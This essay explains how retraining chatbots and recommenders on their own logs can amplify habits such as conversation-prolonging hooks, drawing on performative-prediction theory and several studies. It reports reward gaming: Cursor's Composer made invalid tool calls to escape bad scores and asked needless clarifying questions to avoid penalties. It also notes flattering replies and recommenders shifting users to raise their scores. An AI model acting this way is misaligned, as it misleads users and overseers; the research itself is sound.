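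Much also depends on feedback being equally strong for both videos. Hardt's formula for the general case divides each item's signal by one minus its own feedback, *b*. If *b* is 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B, the end points are 2 minutes for A and 5 for B, so B ends up higher despite its weaker signal. For chatbots, this would matter if some kinds of reply changed their audience more than others. Companionship talk might have a larger effect if people come to want more of it after a model offers it, while instructions for removing a stain probably would not.

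### Models that learn from their own text

Hardt also applies the idea to language models that learn by imitation. With unlimited data and perfect training, a language model reproduces the distribution of its training text exactly. If that text consists only of the previous model's unselected output, the new model is the same as the old one, so repeated imitation doesn't make any habit more common. For example, if 20% of the old model's replies end with a needless offer, 20% of the new model's replies will too.

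This holds even if long conversations take up more of the log than short ones. In Hardt's analysis, training finds the right distribution of replies separately for each context (the conversation so far), so how often a context occurs makes no difference, as long as it occurs at all. The frequencies can matter for a real model, because it has limited capacity and what it learns in one context affects its replies in others. Real training sets are also finite. If a model shows a habit in 20% of its replies, a sample of them might show it in 19% or 21%, and the next model learns that rate instead. Nothing corrects the error, so the habit's frequency drifts at random over repeated retraining, and rare kinds of reply can disappear altogether.

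Independent data, which neither come from the released model nor depend on its users' reactions, supply such a pull. Let *m* be their share of each round's training set, *P*\* their distribution of replies, and *P*ₜ the current model's. Then

*P*ₜ₊₁ = *m* · *P*\* + (1 − *m*) · *P*ₜ

and each round multiplies the distance from *P*\* by 1 − *m*. If 5% of the independent replies end with a needless offer, and they make up a tenth of the training set, the model's rate falls from 20% to about 10% after ten rounds and continues toward 5%. The share doesn't have to stay constant. Shares of one half, one third, one quarter and so on are enough to bring the model all the way, because their sum grows without limit. If the share halves every round, the sum stays finite, and the model stops short of the independent data.

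Developers often keep their old data, which weakens the pull. Suppose each round adds the same amount of text to a growing pool, a tenth of it independent. By the hundredth round, the new independent text makes up only about a thousandth of the pool. Hardt proves that after *t* rounds the remaining gap is roughly proportional to

*t*^(−*r*/(*r* + *g*))

where *r* is the amount of independent text added each round and *g* the amount of model-written text. In the example the exponent is −0.1, so halving the gap takes about a thousand times as many rounds. If the original pool was the size of one round's addition, the rate of needless offers is still about 17% after ten rounds and 15% after a hundred.

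So independent data can reduce a habit that nothing else sustains, but only to the habit's rate in those data. They reduce it less when something keeps reinforcing it. If selection among logged replies multiplies the odds of the needless offer by 1.1 each round, a one-tenth share of independent data in each new training set holds the rate at about 18% instead of bringing it down to 5%.

Logs also contain users' messages, not just the model's output. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train on them. A user's follow-up message often shows what was wrong with a reply, and a model that has read it can usually do better. The method trains the model to reply from the start as it would after reading the follow-up. On real conversations from WildChat, this improved the model's scores on standard tests of alignment and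 instruction-following. Hardt's result for unselected output does not cover such training, because users' messages affect what the model learns.

### Why convergence is not safety

These theorems all concern prediction error, and none includes a term for what happens to people. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe hospital models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. When the estimate is high, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, which can cause the death. The records then show a correct forecast, with no error for retraining to fix. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that result from using a stable model never contradict it.

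A stable model can be bad even by the developer's own measure. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data react weakly enough to the model, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that they can otherwise be far apart. In a simple version of the paper's example, the data point is *z* = 0.8θ and the loss is θ²/2 − θ*z*. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.8, so the model converges to zero. But a model's performative risk is −0.3θ², which is highest at zero. Retraining therefore leads to the worst model available, even though each new model is the best fit to the latest data.

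For chatbots, the more important question is what the stable signal consists of. In the watch-time example, the signal *q* is whatever part of watch time stays the same when the model changes. Hardt suggests that this might be the quality of the video, and concludes that if a click is 90% display ranking and 10% item quality, retraining will eventually "settle on item quality". The mathematics doesn't require this interpretation, because a video can reliably hold people for other reasons.

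Keep the numbers in the table the same, but suppose that video A is a series of cliffhangers that reliably keeps people watching for ten minutes, and video B is a tutorial that answers their question in five. The first model favors the tutorial, but after ten rounds of retraining the platform favors the cliffhangers. This is the result Hardt proves retraining should produce, and it leaves many viewers worse off.

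The same applies if a developer trains a chatbot on the chance that the user will send another message. The stable signal is then whatever reliably gets another message, whichever model is in use. That includes useful answers that raise a new question, faulty code that the user has to complain about, and probably teasers. If people gradually learned to ignore teasers, later rounds of retraining would favor teasers less.

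Hardt's results count against the fear that a small accident in an early model must keep growing as the model is retrained. When feedback is weak enough, or the developer controls it, accidents fade and the stable signal remains. This is good if the signal is close to what helps users. If the signal is partly a taste for cliffhangers, retraining will make the model cater to that taste even if the first model never did.

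### Where chat models depart from the theory

The original theorem requires a loss with a single valley in θ. A large neural network's loss doesn't have this shape, and developers stop training long before they reach an exact minimum. Hardt avoids the problem of shape by working with predictions instead of network weights, but still assumes that every round finds the best possible predictions. The numbers of rounds in the examples above are therefore illustrations, not estimates for any real chatbot.

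The basic theory also assumes that a model leads to the same data whenever a company releases it. But chatbot users learn from experience, and their next request depends on the last answer. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two models that draft emails. Both write a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but the newer one also succeeds with 70% of difficult requests, against 30% for the older. The newer model's routine drafts are more often excellent, so users trust it with harder work. On the second request, the newer model's success rate is 72%, against 83% for the older model, which still gets mostly routine requests. A company that compared overall success rates in an A/B test could keep the worse model.

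Li points out that the opposite can also happen, with a model raising its score by steering people toward easier requests. Average conversation length has the same weakness. A chatbot that drew people from homework questions into personal talk could raise the average even if neither kind of conversation became longer. Farina and Perdomo's theorem allows for data that depend on past models, but it would show only that the series of models predicts these changing conversations well.

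The largest difference is that a chat model writes replies, while the models in most of these theorems predict outcomes. The reward model is the closest match to the watch-time predictor in a chatbot pipeline. Reinforcement learning then pushes the chat model toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including replies it scores highly by mistake, as with the twelfth version of Meta's model. Hardt's proofs let the mix of items change from round to round, but they require that no kind of item disappears from the data. Reinforcement learning can easily violate this condition. If the reward model underrates short, complete answers, the chat model may almost stop writing them. Later logs will then contain few reactions to such answers, leaving a new reward model little evidence that people liked them.

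## How training on logs can favor longer conversations

According to Hardt's analysis, a model that imitates its own unselected replies keeps its habits. Training can therefore favor longer conversations only through some form of selection. A developer can introduce this selection without noticing if long conversations count for more than short ones when a log is turned into a training set.

### Counting replies by conversation length

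Suppose some of a chatbot's opening replies end in a hook, such as a teaser, that makes the user more likely to send another message. To build a training set, the developer makes one example for each reply, containing that reply and the conversation before it, so a conversation with six replies yields six examples. If the developer trains the model only on the last reply in each example, every reply counts once. If the developer trains it on all the replies in each example, the opening reply of the six-reply conversation counts six times, while the opening reply of a conversation that ended after one reply counts once.

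Write *p*ₜ(*y*) for the share of opening replies that are of kind *y* in round *t*. Let *L*(*y*) be the average length of the conversations they start, in turns (a user's message and the reply to it). Out of *N* conversations, *N* · *p*ₜ(*y*) start with this kind of reply, and together they run for *N* · *p*ₜ(*y*) · *L*(*y*) turns. The whole log runs for *N* · *M*ₜ turns, where *M*ₜ is the average length of all conversations. If opening replies count in proportion to length, kind *y* makes up the first total divided by the second. A model that imitates the training set perfectly takes over that share:

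*p*ₜ₊₁(*y*) = *p*ₜ(*y*) · *L*(*y*) / *M*ₜ

Retraining increases the share of opening replies that start longer conversations than average and reduces the share of the rest. If each opening reply counts only once, conversation length has no effect and the shares don't change.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that hooks end 10% of opening replies and lead to conversations of six turns, while plain replies lead to four. Each round of retraining multiplies the odds of a hook by 6/4. The share of hooks goes from 10% to 14%, 20%, 27%, 36%, 46% and, after six rounds, 56%. The average conversation grows from 4.2 turns to 5.1. The developer never measured engagement or looked at a rating, and only trained the model to imitate the log. The log overrepresents hooks (the second premise), imitation passes the bias on (the third), and the next log has the same bias (the fourth).

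The speed of the climb depends on how much a hook lengthens a conversation. If a hook added a tenth to the length instead of a half, reaching 56% would take about 26 rounds. Real fine-tuning also moves a model only part of the way toward its training data, which slows the climb but doesn't reverse it. If users grew tired of hooks and stopped answering them, *L*(*y*) would fall and the climb would stop.

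The formula does not account for benefit to the user, so short answers that fully resolve a question lose share of the training data both to good answers that raise a new question and to faulty code.

Adding independent data slows or stops the rise in replies that end in hooks. Suppose this data makes up a share *m* of each training set, and 10% of its replies end in hooks, as in the original model. The rest of the set comes from the log, weighted by length as before.

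| Independent share of each training set | Hooks after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 6 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 27% | 56% | 100% |
| One tenth | 14% | 24% | 42% | 74% |
| One quarter | 13% | 20% | 28% | 40% |
| One half | 12% | 15% | 16% | 16% |

Making independent data a tenth of the training mix barely slows the spread of hooks in the early rounds. While hooks are rare, the weighting multiplies their share by nearly 1.5 each round, and mixing in a fraction *m* of independent data multiplies it by 1 − *m*. The product falls below one only when *m* is more than a third. Even if the independent data contained no hooks, hooks would still settle at 70% with a one-tenth share of that data, whereas a one-half share would eliminate them.

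### The same update from users' choices

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study an update of the same form. Their main example is an image generator that shows a user several pictures for one prompt. The user picks a favorite, and the favorites become training data for the next model. They assume that the chance of picking picture *x* is proportional to *e*^*r*(*x*), where *r* is a reward that stands for the user's taste. This is the Bradley–Terry model extended to more than two options. When users choose among very many pictures, the new model is

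*p*ₜ₊₁(*x*) = *p*ₜ(*x*) · *e*^*r*(*x*) / (average of *e*^*r* under *p*ₜ)

Replacing *e*^*r* here with average conversation length gives the length-weighted update. The implied reward is the logarithm of that average, so in the example a hook's reward is higher than a plain reply's by ln(6/4), or about 0.41.

Ferbach and colleagues then connect the update to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which maximizes a reward *r* minus a penalty equal to β times the distance from the original model *p*₀. The best possible model under that method has probabilities proportional to *p*₀ · *e*^(*r*/β). After *t* rounds of training on users' picks, the probabilities are proportional to *p*₀ · *e*^(*tr*), which is the same expression with β = 1/*t*. Six rounds of length-weighted imitation therefore produce the same model as reinforcement learning would have with log length as its reward and β =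 1/6. Each further round in effect weakens the penalty, although nobody has set a reward or a penalty.

They prove that a model trained only on picked samples converges to the highest reward that the first model had some chance of reaching, and outputs with lower reward disappear. If there were several kinds of hook, the one that held people longest would eventually displace the others, however rare it was at the start. They also prove that the average of *e*^*r* rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. In the length example, the rise is exactly the variance divided by the average, so conversations lengthen fastest while hooks and plain replies are about equally common, then more slowly as hooks take over.

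Selection is weaker when users have fewer replies to choose from, as when a chatbot sometimes shows two side by side. If users picked a hook over a plain reply 60% of the time, the same six-to-four ratio, the hooks' share would rise from 10% to 11.8% in the first round instead of to 14%.

Two more theorems cover training sets that also include data from a fixed reference. The average reward still ends up higher than in the reference. The model is guaranteed to stay within a known distance of the reference, but only if picked samples make up less than 1/*K* of the training set, where *K* is the number of options per choice (so less than half with two options).

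Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on toy data and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, but not on chat. In each round, their generator produced 50,000 images, of which a simulated choice kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that an image showed an airplane, the output collapsed toward airplanes within ten rounds. In a run closer to the worry about chatbots, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it assigned, so no class had an intended advantage. Some classes still grew at the expense of others because the classifier was more confident about them. When real photographs made up two thirds of each training set, the classes stayed roughly equal and the reward rose before leveling off. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) repeats such experiments with an attacker who distorts the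 choices, and finds that a limited amount of real data does not undo the damage.

### Drift without weighting

Hardt's result that imitation without selection changes nothing assumes that training fits each context separately. Real networks don't fit contexts separately, so habits from long conversations can spread to short ones even if every reply counts once.

Suppose a log contains equal numbers of practical questions and companionship chats. The practical questions get two replies each, 5% of which end with hooks, and the companionship chats get eight replies each, 30% of which end with hooks. Overall, 25% of the replies in the log end with hooks. A model that learned a separate rate for each kind of conversation would keep both rates, but one that could learn only a single rate would end 25% of all its replies with hooks, five times the original rate for practical questions. Real networks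 are somewhere in between, and large ones are probably closer to the first case because they distinguish topics well.

This kind of drift is milder than length weighting. It spreads a habit from conversations where it is common to conversations where it is rare, and on its own it can't push the habit above its rate in the conversations it came from. It can spread good habits too.

There is some direct evidence that uneven training data matters. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) retrained small language models after every simulated day on their own work as shopping and customer-service assistants. In the customer-service runs, the training examples covered some skills much more than others, and the models then forgot skills, which Kongsilp attributes to the uneven coverage. The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial chatbots, and forgetting a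 skill is different from learning to use a hook. But both depend on training in one context changing behavior in another.

### How a log becomes a training set

Every selection step can be written in the same form as the length-weighted update, with a reply's new share proportional to its old share times the average weight the step gives it. Whether the step favors longer conversations depends on whether that weight goes up when the conversation continues.

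A minimum-length filter gives weight zero to conversations that stop after one reply. Researchers have a good reason to use one, since a conversation without a follow-up contains no reaction to learn from. Kleine Buening and colleagues dropped around 6,000 of about 20,000 conversations because they had only one prompt and one reply. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, also discard sessions with no follow-up. Imitating the replies that survive such a filter would work much like length weighting. If 60% of hooks and 40% of plain replies got a follow-up, the odds of a hook would again rise by half each round. Both teams, however, use the follow-ups to improve the surviving replies rather than imitating them.

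A long conversation can also count for more because it supplies several training examples. Kleine Buening and colleagues turned their remaining 14,000 conversations into about 50,000 examples, one for each follow-up, so a conversation with nine follow-ups supplied nine times as many as a conversation with one. They trained only on the reply that each follow-up answers, which avoids counting opening replies more than once, but long conversations still shape more of the training. Kongsilp's set-up can count a successful attempt at a task once for each step, or correct for length by spreading the training loss over the steps, so that an attempt with 15 steps counts as much as one with three. A chat developer could do the same with the turns of a conversation.

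Some filters instead remove long conversations or heavy users. Jin and colleagues excluded WildChat conversations of more than ten turns, to keep the data focused on tasks, and users with more than 100 conversations, who were often running automated prompts. But they also kept only users with at least three conversations and meaningful feedback, which favors people who came back. They replaced ChatGPT's replies with ones written by a different model, so ChatGPT's habits could not pass directly into the model they trained.

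Discarding failed examples is a less obvious kind of selection. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the team behind the code editor Cursor trains its programming model, Composer, on users' reactions. The team at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not receive a bad score. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

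### What a reaction counts for

User signals add a second layer of weights. Meta's continuation signal is the clearest example, since it counts another user message in the reply's favor. Liu, Zhang and Choi's *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) gives reason to doubt that another message is a good sign. They hand-labeled every user message after the first in 34 WildChat conversations. From the fifth turn on, 85 of 86 messages contained feedback on the previous reply. Later feedback was often negative and rarely praise. The sample is small, but the result agrees with Jin and colleagues' much larger automatic count. In conversations like these, a weight that rises with each further message would often reward replies that went wrong.

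Praise is also a flawed training signal. Liu and colleagues found that prompts whose replies drew praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen prompts. When they read these prompts, they saw that users tended to praise a model for not refusing an inappropriate request. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, many of the praised exchanges were attempts to get around a model's safety rules. Liu and colleagues report that promoting praised replies and suppressing criticized ones can make a model worse.

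Kongsilp measured how misread user reactions affect a model over many rounds of training, in 127 runs of up to a simulated year. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks for a simulated user, a judge decided which attempts had gone well, and each night the model trained on those. One judge was a separate small model that read only the user's request and reaction. An early version mistook users politely giving up ("thank you for trying, I'll look on my own") for success, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night's training. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs stayed close to the results of a perfect judge for two weeks, then declined.

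In the customer-service tasks, users could not see whether the assistant had done what it promised. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which customers had thanked the assistant. Across the 97 shopping runs of two weeks, those with a larger share of failures among the accepted attempts tended strongly to end with worse performance (a rank correlation of −0.81). These results don't directly concern engagement, but they show that a judge's errors can carry over from round to round and do serious damage, as the fourth premise requires. Users who can't tell that a flattering reply is wrong thank the assistant warmly for it, much as those customers thanked it for its failures.

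A model can also learn to prolong a conversation when its reward doesn't depend on the number of messages. Composer's reward was based partly on its edits to users' code, and bad edits lost points. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Such questions help when a request is ambiguous, but the reward favored asking them far more often than was useful. Jackson and colleagues report that the rate of edits would have dropped steeply without intervention. They noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

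These signals can come from a very large number of users. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* describes an autocomplete model that handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions programmers accept. Composer can complete a retraining round in about five hours. At that rate, the six rounds in the length-weighting example would take about 30 hours, compared with about half a year at Meta's pace. Fast rounds also keep the training data fresh, which Jackson, Trapani and colleagues think reduces the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps.

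Most recent methods for learning from chat logs rely on the user's next message, but differ in how they interpret it. Wang and colleagues have a model turn complaints into rules, such as "use plainer language", and rewrite the reply to follow them. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) describes a method that also learns from the request, the logged reply and the next message. Under this method, a message may support several changes, each suited to different tasks, or give no reliable reason to change anything. Nie and colleagues regard the use of user signals in reinforcement learning as an open research question.

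| Method | What it learns from | If the user leaves after the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, rewrites | A renewed attempt with feedback | No training pair |
| Jin and colleagues, user-based rewards | A reward model's ranking of 64 new replies, given a summary of the user's preferences | The request can still be used |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | The next message | Conversation dropped if it has no follow-up |
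| Wang and colleagues | Rules drawn from the user's feedback | Session dropped if it has no follow-up |
| Kongsilp, separate judge | A clear verdict in the user's reaction | Nothing learned |
| Nie and colleagues, continuation signal | Whether another message arrives | Counts against the reply |

None of these methods gives a reply credit for ending a conversation by answering the question. Jin and colleagues note that praise is rare because satisfied users often stop replying, so the logs may not show that the most successful replies worked. Success is easier to detect in programming, where Cursor can check whether an edit is still in the codebase later and counts a dissatisfied follow-up as a bad sign.

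Methods that learn from corrections may even discourage teasers. The bread recipe ends by mentioning one mistake that ruins the crust, and the user writes "what mistake?" Kleine Buening and colleagues' method trains the model to reply as it would have if it had seen that message in advance. It would presumably have named the mistake in the recipe, so the teaser should become less likely. In one of their examples, a user asks for a more direct answer, and the method lowers the probability of the filler words in the original reply. The same log can therefore push a model toward teasers or away from them, depending on whether the developer treats "what mistake?" as approval or as a complaint.

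### Who is in the log

If every message in a log counts equally, the people who write most get most of the weight. The 19 chat histories that Moore and colleagues studied averaged more than 20,000 messages each. Nearly 200,000 people would each have to ask one question and get one answer to match the combined size of those histories. The 19 users had reported psychological harm from chatbots, so a developer probably wouldn't want their conversations to count for that much. Variety also seems to improve training. When Jin and colleagues compared data from 1,268 users with an equal amount from ten heavy users, the data from 1,268 users produced the better model.

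People who have left supply no new data at all. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, analyzed what this does over many rounds. A speech recognizer that makes more mistakes with some accents loses more of the people who have them. The next training set then contains less of their speech, and the next model serves them worse. In the paper's notation, the expected number of users from group *k* in the next round is

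λₖ(*t* + 1) = λₖ(*t*) · ν(*R*ₖ) + *b*ₖ

where *R*ₖ is the model's average error for the group, ν is the fraction of users who stay at that level of error, and *b*ₖ is the number of new arrivals.

A model that starts out fair can still come to favor one group if the starting point is unstable. In one example, half the users want the model to output −1 and half want +1, and the model minimizes its average squared error. An output of zero treats the groups equally. But if chance makes one group slightly larger, the output moves toward what that group wants. The other group then leaves a little faster, which moves the output further. Hashimoto and colleagues show that, with a natural choice of the retention function ν, even the slightest imbalance grows until the model serves only one group.

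The researchers also had 1,000 crowdworkers copy tweets using an autocomplete keyboard. Some tweets were in African-American English and others in Standard American English. The workers rated the keyboard and said whether they would keep using it, and the researchers simulated the later rounds from these answers. Ordinary training gave the African-American English group a median satisfaction of 3.7 out of 5 and a retention rate of 0.7. A method that concentrates on the examples with the highest errors raised these to 4.0 and 0.85 without group labels. The method works only while the smaller group still makes up some minimum share of the data.

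For a chatbot, the groups could be people who like hooks and people who don't. Suppose the groups start out equal in size, and each round 20% of those who dislike hooks leave, compared with 5% of the others. If nobody new arrives, the people who dislike hooks make up about 30% of users after five rounds. Average ratings of hooks would rise each round even though nobody had changed their mind. The reverse could happen if a terse chatbot drove away people who wanted company. In both cases, the log would reflect the people who kept using earlier models.

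### Checkpoints and release gates

Training produces a series of saved models, called checkpoints, often with several variants of each, and developers choose among them by some score. If a team picks the best of eight candidates whose scores vary at random, the winner will score about 1.4 standard deviations above the average. If the score has a correlation of 0.5 with the use of hooks, the winner will also be about 0.7 standard deviations above average in hooks, even if all eight came from the same training data. Scoring checkpoints on accuracy or safety would not have this effect unless those scores also correlated with hooks.

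Release gates repeat the selection using live users' responses, a process that has been compared to evolution. Updates to a model or its instructions have unplanned side effects, which resemble mutations. An update passes an A/B test if users respond well, and retention and engagement are easier to measure than whether users got what they needed. Over many releases, changes that retain users survive, whatever the reason those users stay. The gate also resembles reinforcement learning with a reward of one or zero, except that it accepts or rejects a whole update instead of a single reply.

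Those who make this argument concede that the selection is weak. Each test gives a yes or no on a proposed update, which is at most about one bit of information, and they doubt that such tests have shaped models much so far. A training set of user signals, by comparison, can contain millions of reactions to particular replies.

A weak selection effect can add up if it always acts in the same direction. Suppose each update randomly raised or lowered a model's tendency to use hooks, typically by about one unit, and the gate passed every update that raised it and rejected the rest. The average gain would be 0.4 units per proposed update, or 10 units after 25 tests. Without a gate, the increases and decreases would partly cancel, and the total would typically end within about five units of zero. Real gates are much less focused on hooks, because each decision also reflects speed, accuracy, price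 and everything else that users notice. Most updates also probably change hooks very little.

Whether retraining favors longer conversations also depends on what a company measures before releasing a new version. Meta's tests measure engagement. Cursor runs a new version of Composer through its own programming tests before release to catch regressions, and has used A/B tests to measure how many of the model's edits remain in users' code. Selecting on those measures is unlikely to favor hooks that prolong a conversation. OpenAI released its flattering update of April 2025 partly because the A/B results were favorable.

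A gating test that tracks return visits can detect people leaving, which a log cannot, but only while the test runs. Meta's tests typically last a week, so they would miss someone who gets tired of teasers after two months. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) argues that A/B tests of recommendation systems can lead to false conclusions because users come and go.

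## Feedback loops in recommender systems

Recommender systems choose which videos, posts or products each person sees, and companies were retraining them on users' reactions long before ChatGPT appeared. Researchers have therefore had more time to study them than any other product that shapes its own training data. Their work supports three claims, any of which could be true without the others: repeated retraining can amplify small differences, ranking by engagement can show people things they say they do not want, and a system can raise its own score by changing its users. The evidence for the second claim comes from studies of people, while the evidence for the other two comes mostly from simulations.

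### How loops amplify

In Hardt's watch-time model, each video has a fixed appeal, which retraining can eventually recover. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa et al., 2019) studies what happens if people's interests change with what they see. It distinguishes the echo chamber, in which repeated exposure changes a person's interest, from the filter bubble, in which the system shows only a narrow selection.

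In their simulation, a user's interest in an item *a* is a number μ, positive for liking and negative for dislike. When the system shows the item, the user clicks with probability 1/(1 + e^−μ). A click raises the interest by a small amount δ, and a showing without a click lowers it by δ. The average change per showing is therefore

δ · (2/(1 + e^−μ) − 1)

At an interest of 1, the user clicks 73% of the time, so each showing raises interest by 0.46δ on average. If δ is 0.01, it takes about 160 showings to reach an interest of 2, where the user clicks 88% of the time. An item that starts at −1 falls at the same rate. An item that starts at zero could rise or fall, depending on whether the user happens to click the first few times it is shown.

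Jiang and colleagues prove two general results about an item that the system keeps showing forever. The first is that a user's interest will eventually leave any range, however wide, if there is some level above which the next showing always has a chance of raising interest and below which it always has a chance of lowering it. This result is weak because it also covers interest that occasionally moves far away and comes back. The second result, that interest moves to one extreme and stays there, also requires that each change in interest be limited in size and that the average outward push not fade as interest becomes extreme.

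Whether real interests behave this way depends on how people respond to repetition. In a simpler version of the model, each showing changes interest by *k*μ + *b*, where μ is the current level of interest. If *k* is positive, interest grows exponentially. If *k* is between −2 and 0, so that people tire of what they see often, interest settles at −*b*/*k*. The paper does not estimate *k* for any real product.

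The recommender affects how fast interests drift. The researchers simulated five recommenders, each choosing five items at a time from a pool of 100 over 5,000 steps. They drew each item's δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so for some items a click reduced interest. The table lists the recommenders from slowest to fastest drift.

| Recommender | What it shows | When new items keep arriving |
|---|---|---|
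| Random | Five items at random | Drift stops even if the pool grows slowly |
| Upper confidence bound | Untried items first, then items with many clicks or few showings | Drift almost stops even if the pool grows slowly |
| Thompson sampling | Items with high click rates in a random draw from its current estimates | Drift stops only if the pool grows in proportion to time |
| Oracle | The items the user likes most at the moment | Drift continues |
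| Optimal oracle | The items with the largest δ | Drift continues |

With every recommender except the random one, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most. In this model, the optimal oracle changes users' interests fastest and also earns the most clicks in the long run. This result follows from the assumption that clicks increase interest, so the simulation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

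A little random noise in the oracle's choices made interests drift faster, because it uncovered items that reinforced themselves more strongly than the current favorites. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the drift. Steadily adding new items slowed it more effectively, provided the recommender tried them. With a fixed pool, the system must show at least one item repeatedly, but if the pool grows at a constant rate, the system can cap how often anyone sees the same item.

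Loops can also narrow what people consume even when their tastes never change. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. At each step, ten new items arrived and each user chose one item. Users knew nearly all of an item's value to them in advance, but they favored items near the top of the list. The weight for position *n* was *n*^−0.8, so the second item had to look 74% more valuable than the first to be chosen over it. As in Hardt's model, the ranking therefore influences the choices that the recommender later learns from.

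Chaney and colleagues measured how alike users became with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two users have both consumed divided by the number that either has consumed. If two users have each watched ten videos and five are the same, the index is 5/15, or a third. Some overlap is good, since users with similar tastes should like similar things, so the researchers compared each recommender with an ideal one that knew every user's true tastes.

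After a single round of training, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference then faded. When the system retrained at every step, every method except random recommendation made users more alike than the ideal recommender did, and the excess kept growing with further rounds without a matching gain in how much users valued what they got. Users who lost the most value tended to be those whose behavior had moved closest to their nearest neighbor's. Ranking by popularity increased similarity across the whole population the most, and matching items to users by their attributes increased it the least.

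The contrast between single and repeated training bears directly on the fourth premise, that effects accumulate over retraining rounds. The comparison is imperfect because the single-training runs collected data for 50 steps before the first training, and the repeated runs for only ten. The simulation shows sameness accumulating, but it can't show a rise in engagement because every user consumes exactly one item per step.

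The researchers' early tests suggest that the loop is partly avoidable. Reweighting logged choices to correct for the recommender's influence made users less alike and increased the value they received. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) similarly proposes estimating how people would rate an item if the system recommended it to them, instead of learning directly from the observed ratings. Both approaches require a record of what the system showed and why.

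### What people click and what they want

A feedback loop does little harm if it amplifies something people want. The best test of whether engagement shows what people want comes from Twitter, before it became X. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter's ranking in April 2023 relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Twitter's own randomized tests had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a chronological feed.

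In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. For each person, the extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown. The researchers also obtained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they reported what emotions it expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Many people took part more than once, so the researchers collected 1,730 completed surveys.

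| Share of tweets | Chronological | Ranked by engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Political tweets expressing anger | 52% | 62% |
| Political tweets hostile to the other political side | 37% | 44% |
| All tweets of a kind the reader wanted | 63% | 65% |
| Political tweets of a kind the reader wanted | 60% | 56% |
| Political tweets of a kind the reader did not want | 16% | 22% |

Ranked tweets were angrier overall, by 0.47 standard deviations, and made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. The researchers had registered these comparisons in advance, and the results were similar when GPT-4 labeled the tweets instead of the readers.

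In Milli and colleagues' study of Twitter, engagement was a passable guide to what readers wanted on most subjects but a poor one on politics. Readers slightly preferred the ranked tweets across the whole feed, so the study's conclusion that engagement ranking does not cater to what users say they want is supported only for political tweets. The study also can't show that the unwanted political tweets kept people on the site, because Twitter's tests measured time spent only for the feed as a whole.

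The researchers then simulated a different ranking. They took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and kept the ten the person most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less hostility between political sides.

However, almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. People had asked for a more pleasant feed, but it would have shown them fewer opposing views. Breaking ties in favor of less hostile tweets avoided much of this problem, because it greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more from their own side.

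This part of the study was exploratory, and nobody used the new feed, so its effect on time spent is unknown. A real platform would also have far more than 20 tweets to choose from, including polite ones from the other side. Even so, the result is a reason for chatbot developers to be careful about replacing engagement with direct questions about what users like. Cheng and colleagues found that people rate flattering replies more highly, and people asked which of two replies they want may well choose the one that agrees with them.

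### When changing the user pays

A recommender that predicts clicks can become more accurate by making its users easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study when training leads a system to do this. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's data that the algorithm causes. A news feed can cause it by driving away moderate readers with inflammatory articles, or by changing what the remaining readers like. The shift can also be useful, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents the crash it predicted.

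An algorithm has an incentive to cause such a shift whenever the shift would improve its score, but training may never lead it to do so. If training rewards only the next click, a recommender isn't rewarded for how today's article affects tomorrow's clicks. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive "hidden", and they built small "unit tests" to find out which training methods lead an algorithm to act on it.

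One test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the last move | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the last move | 0.5 | 0 |

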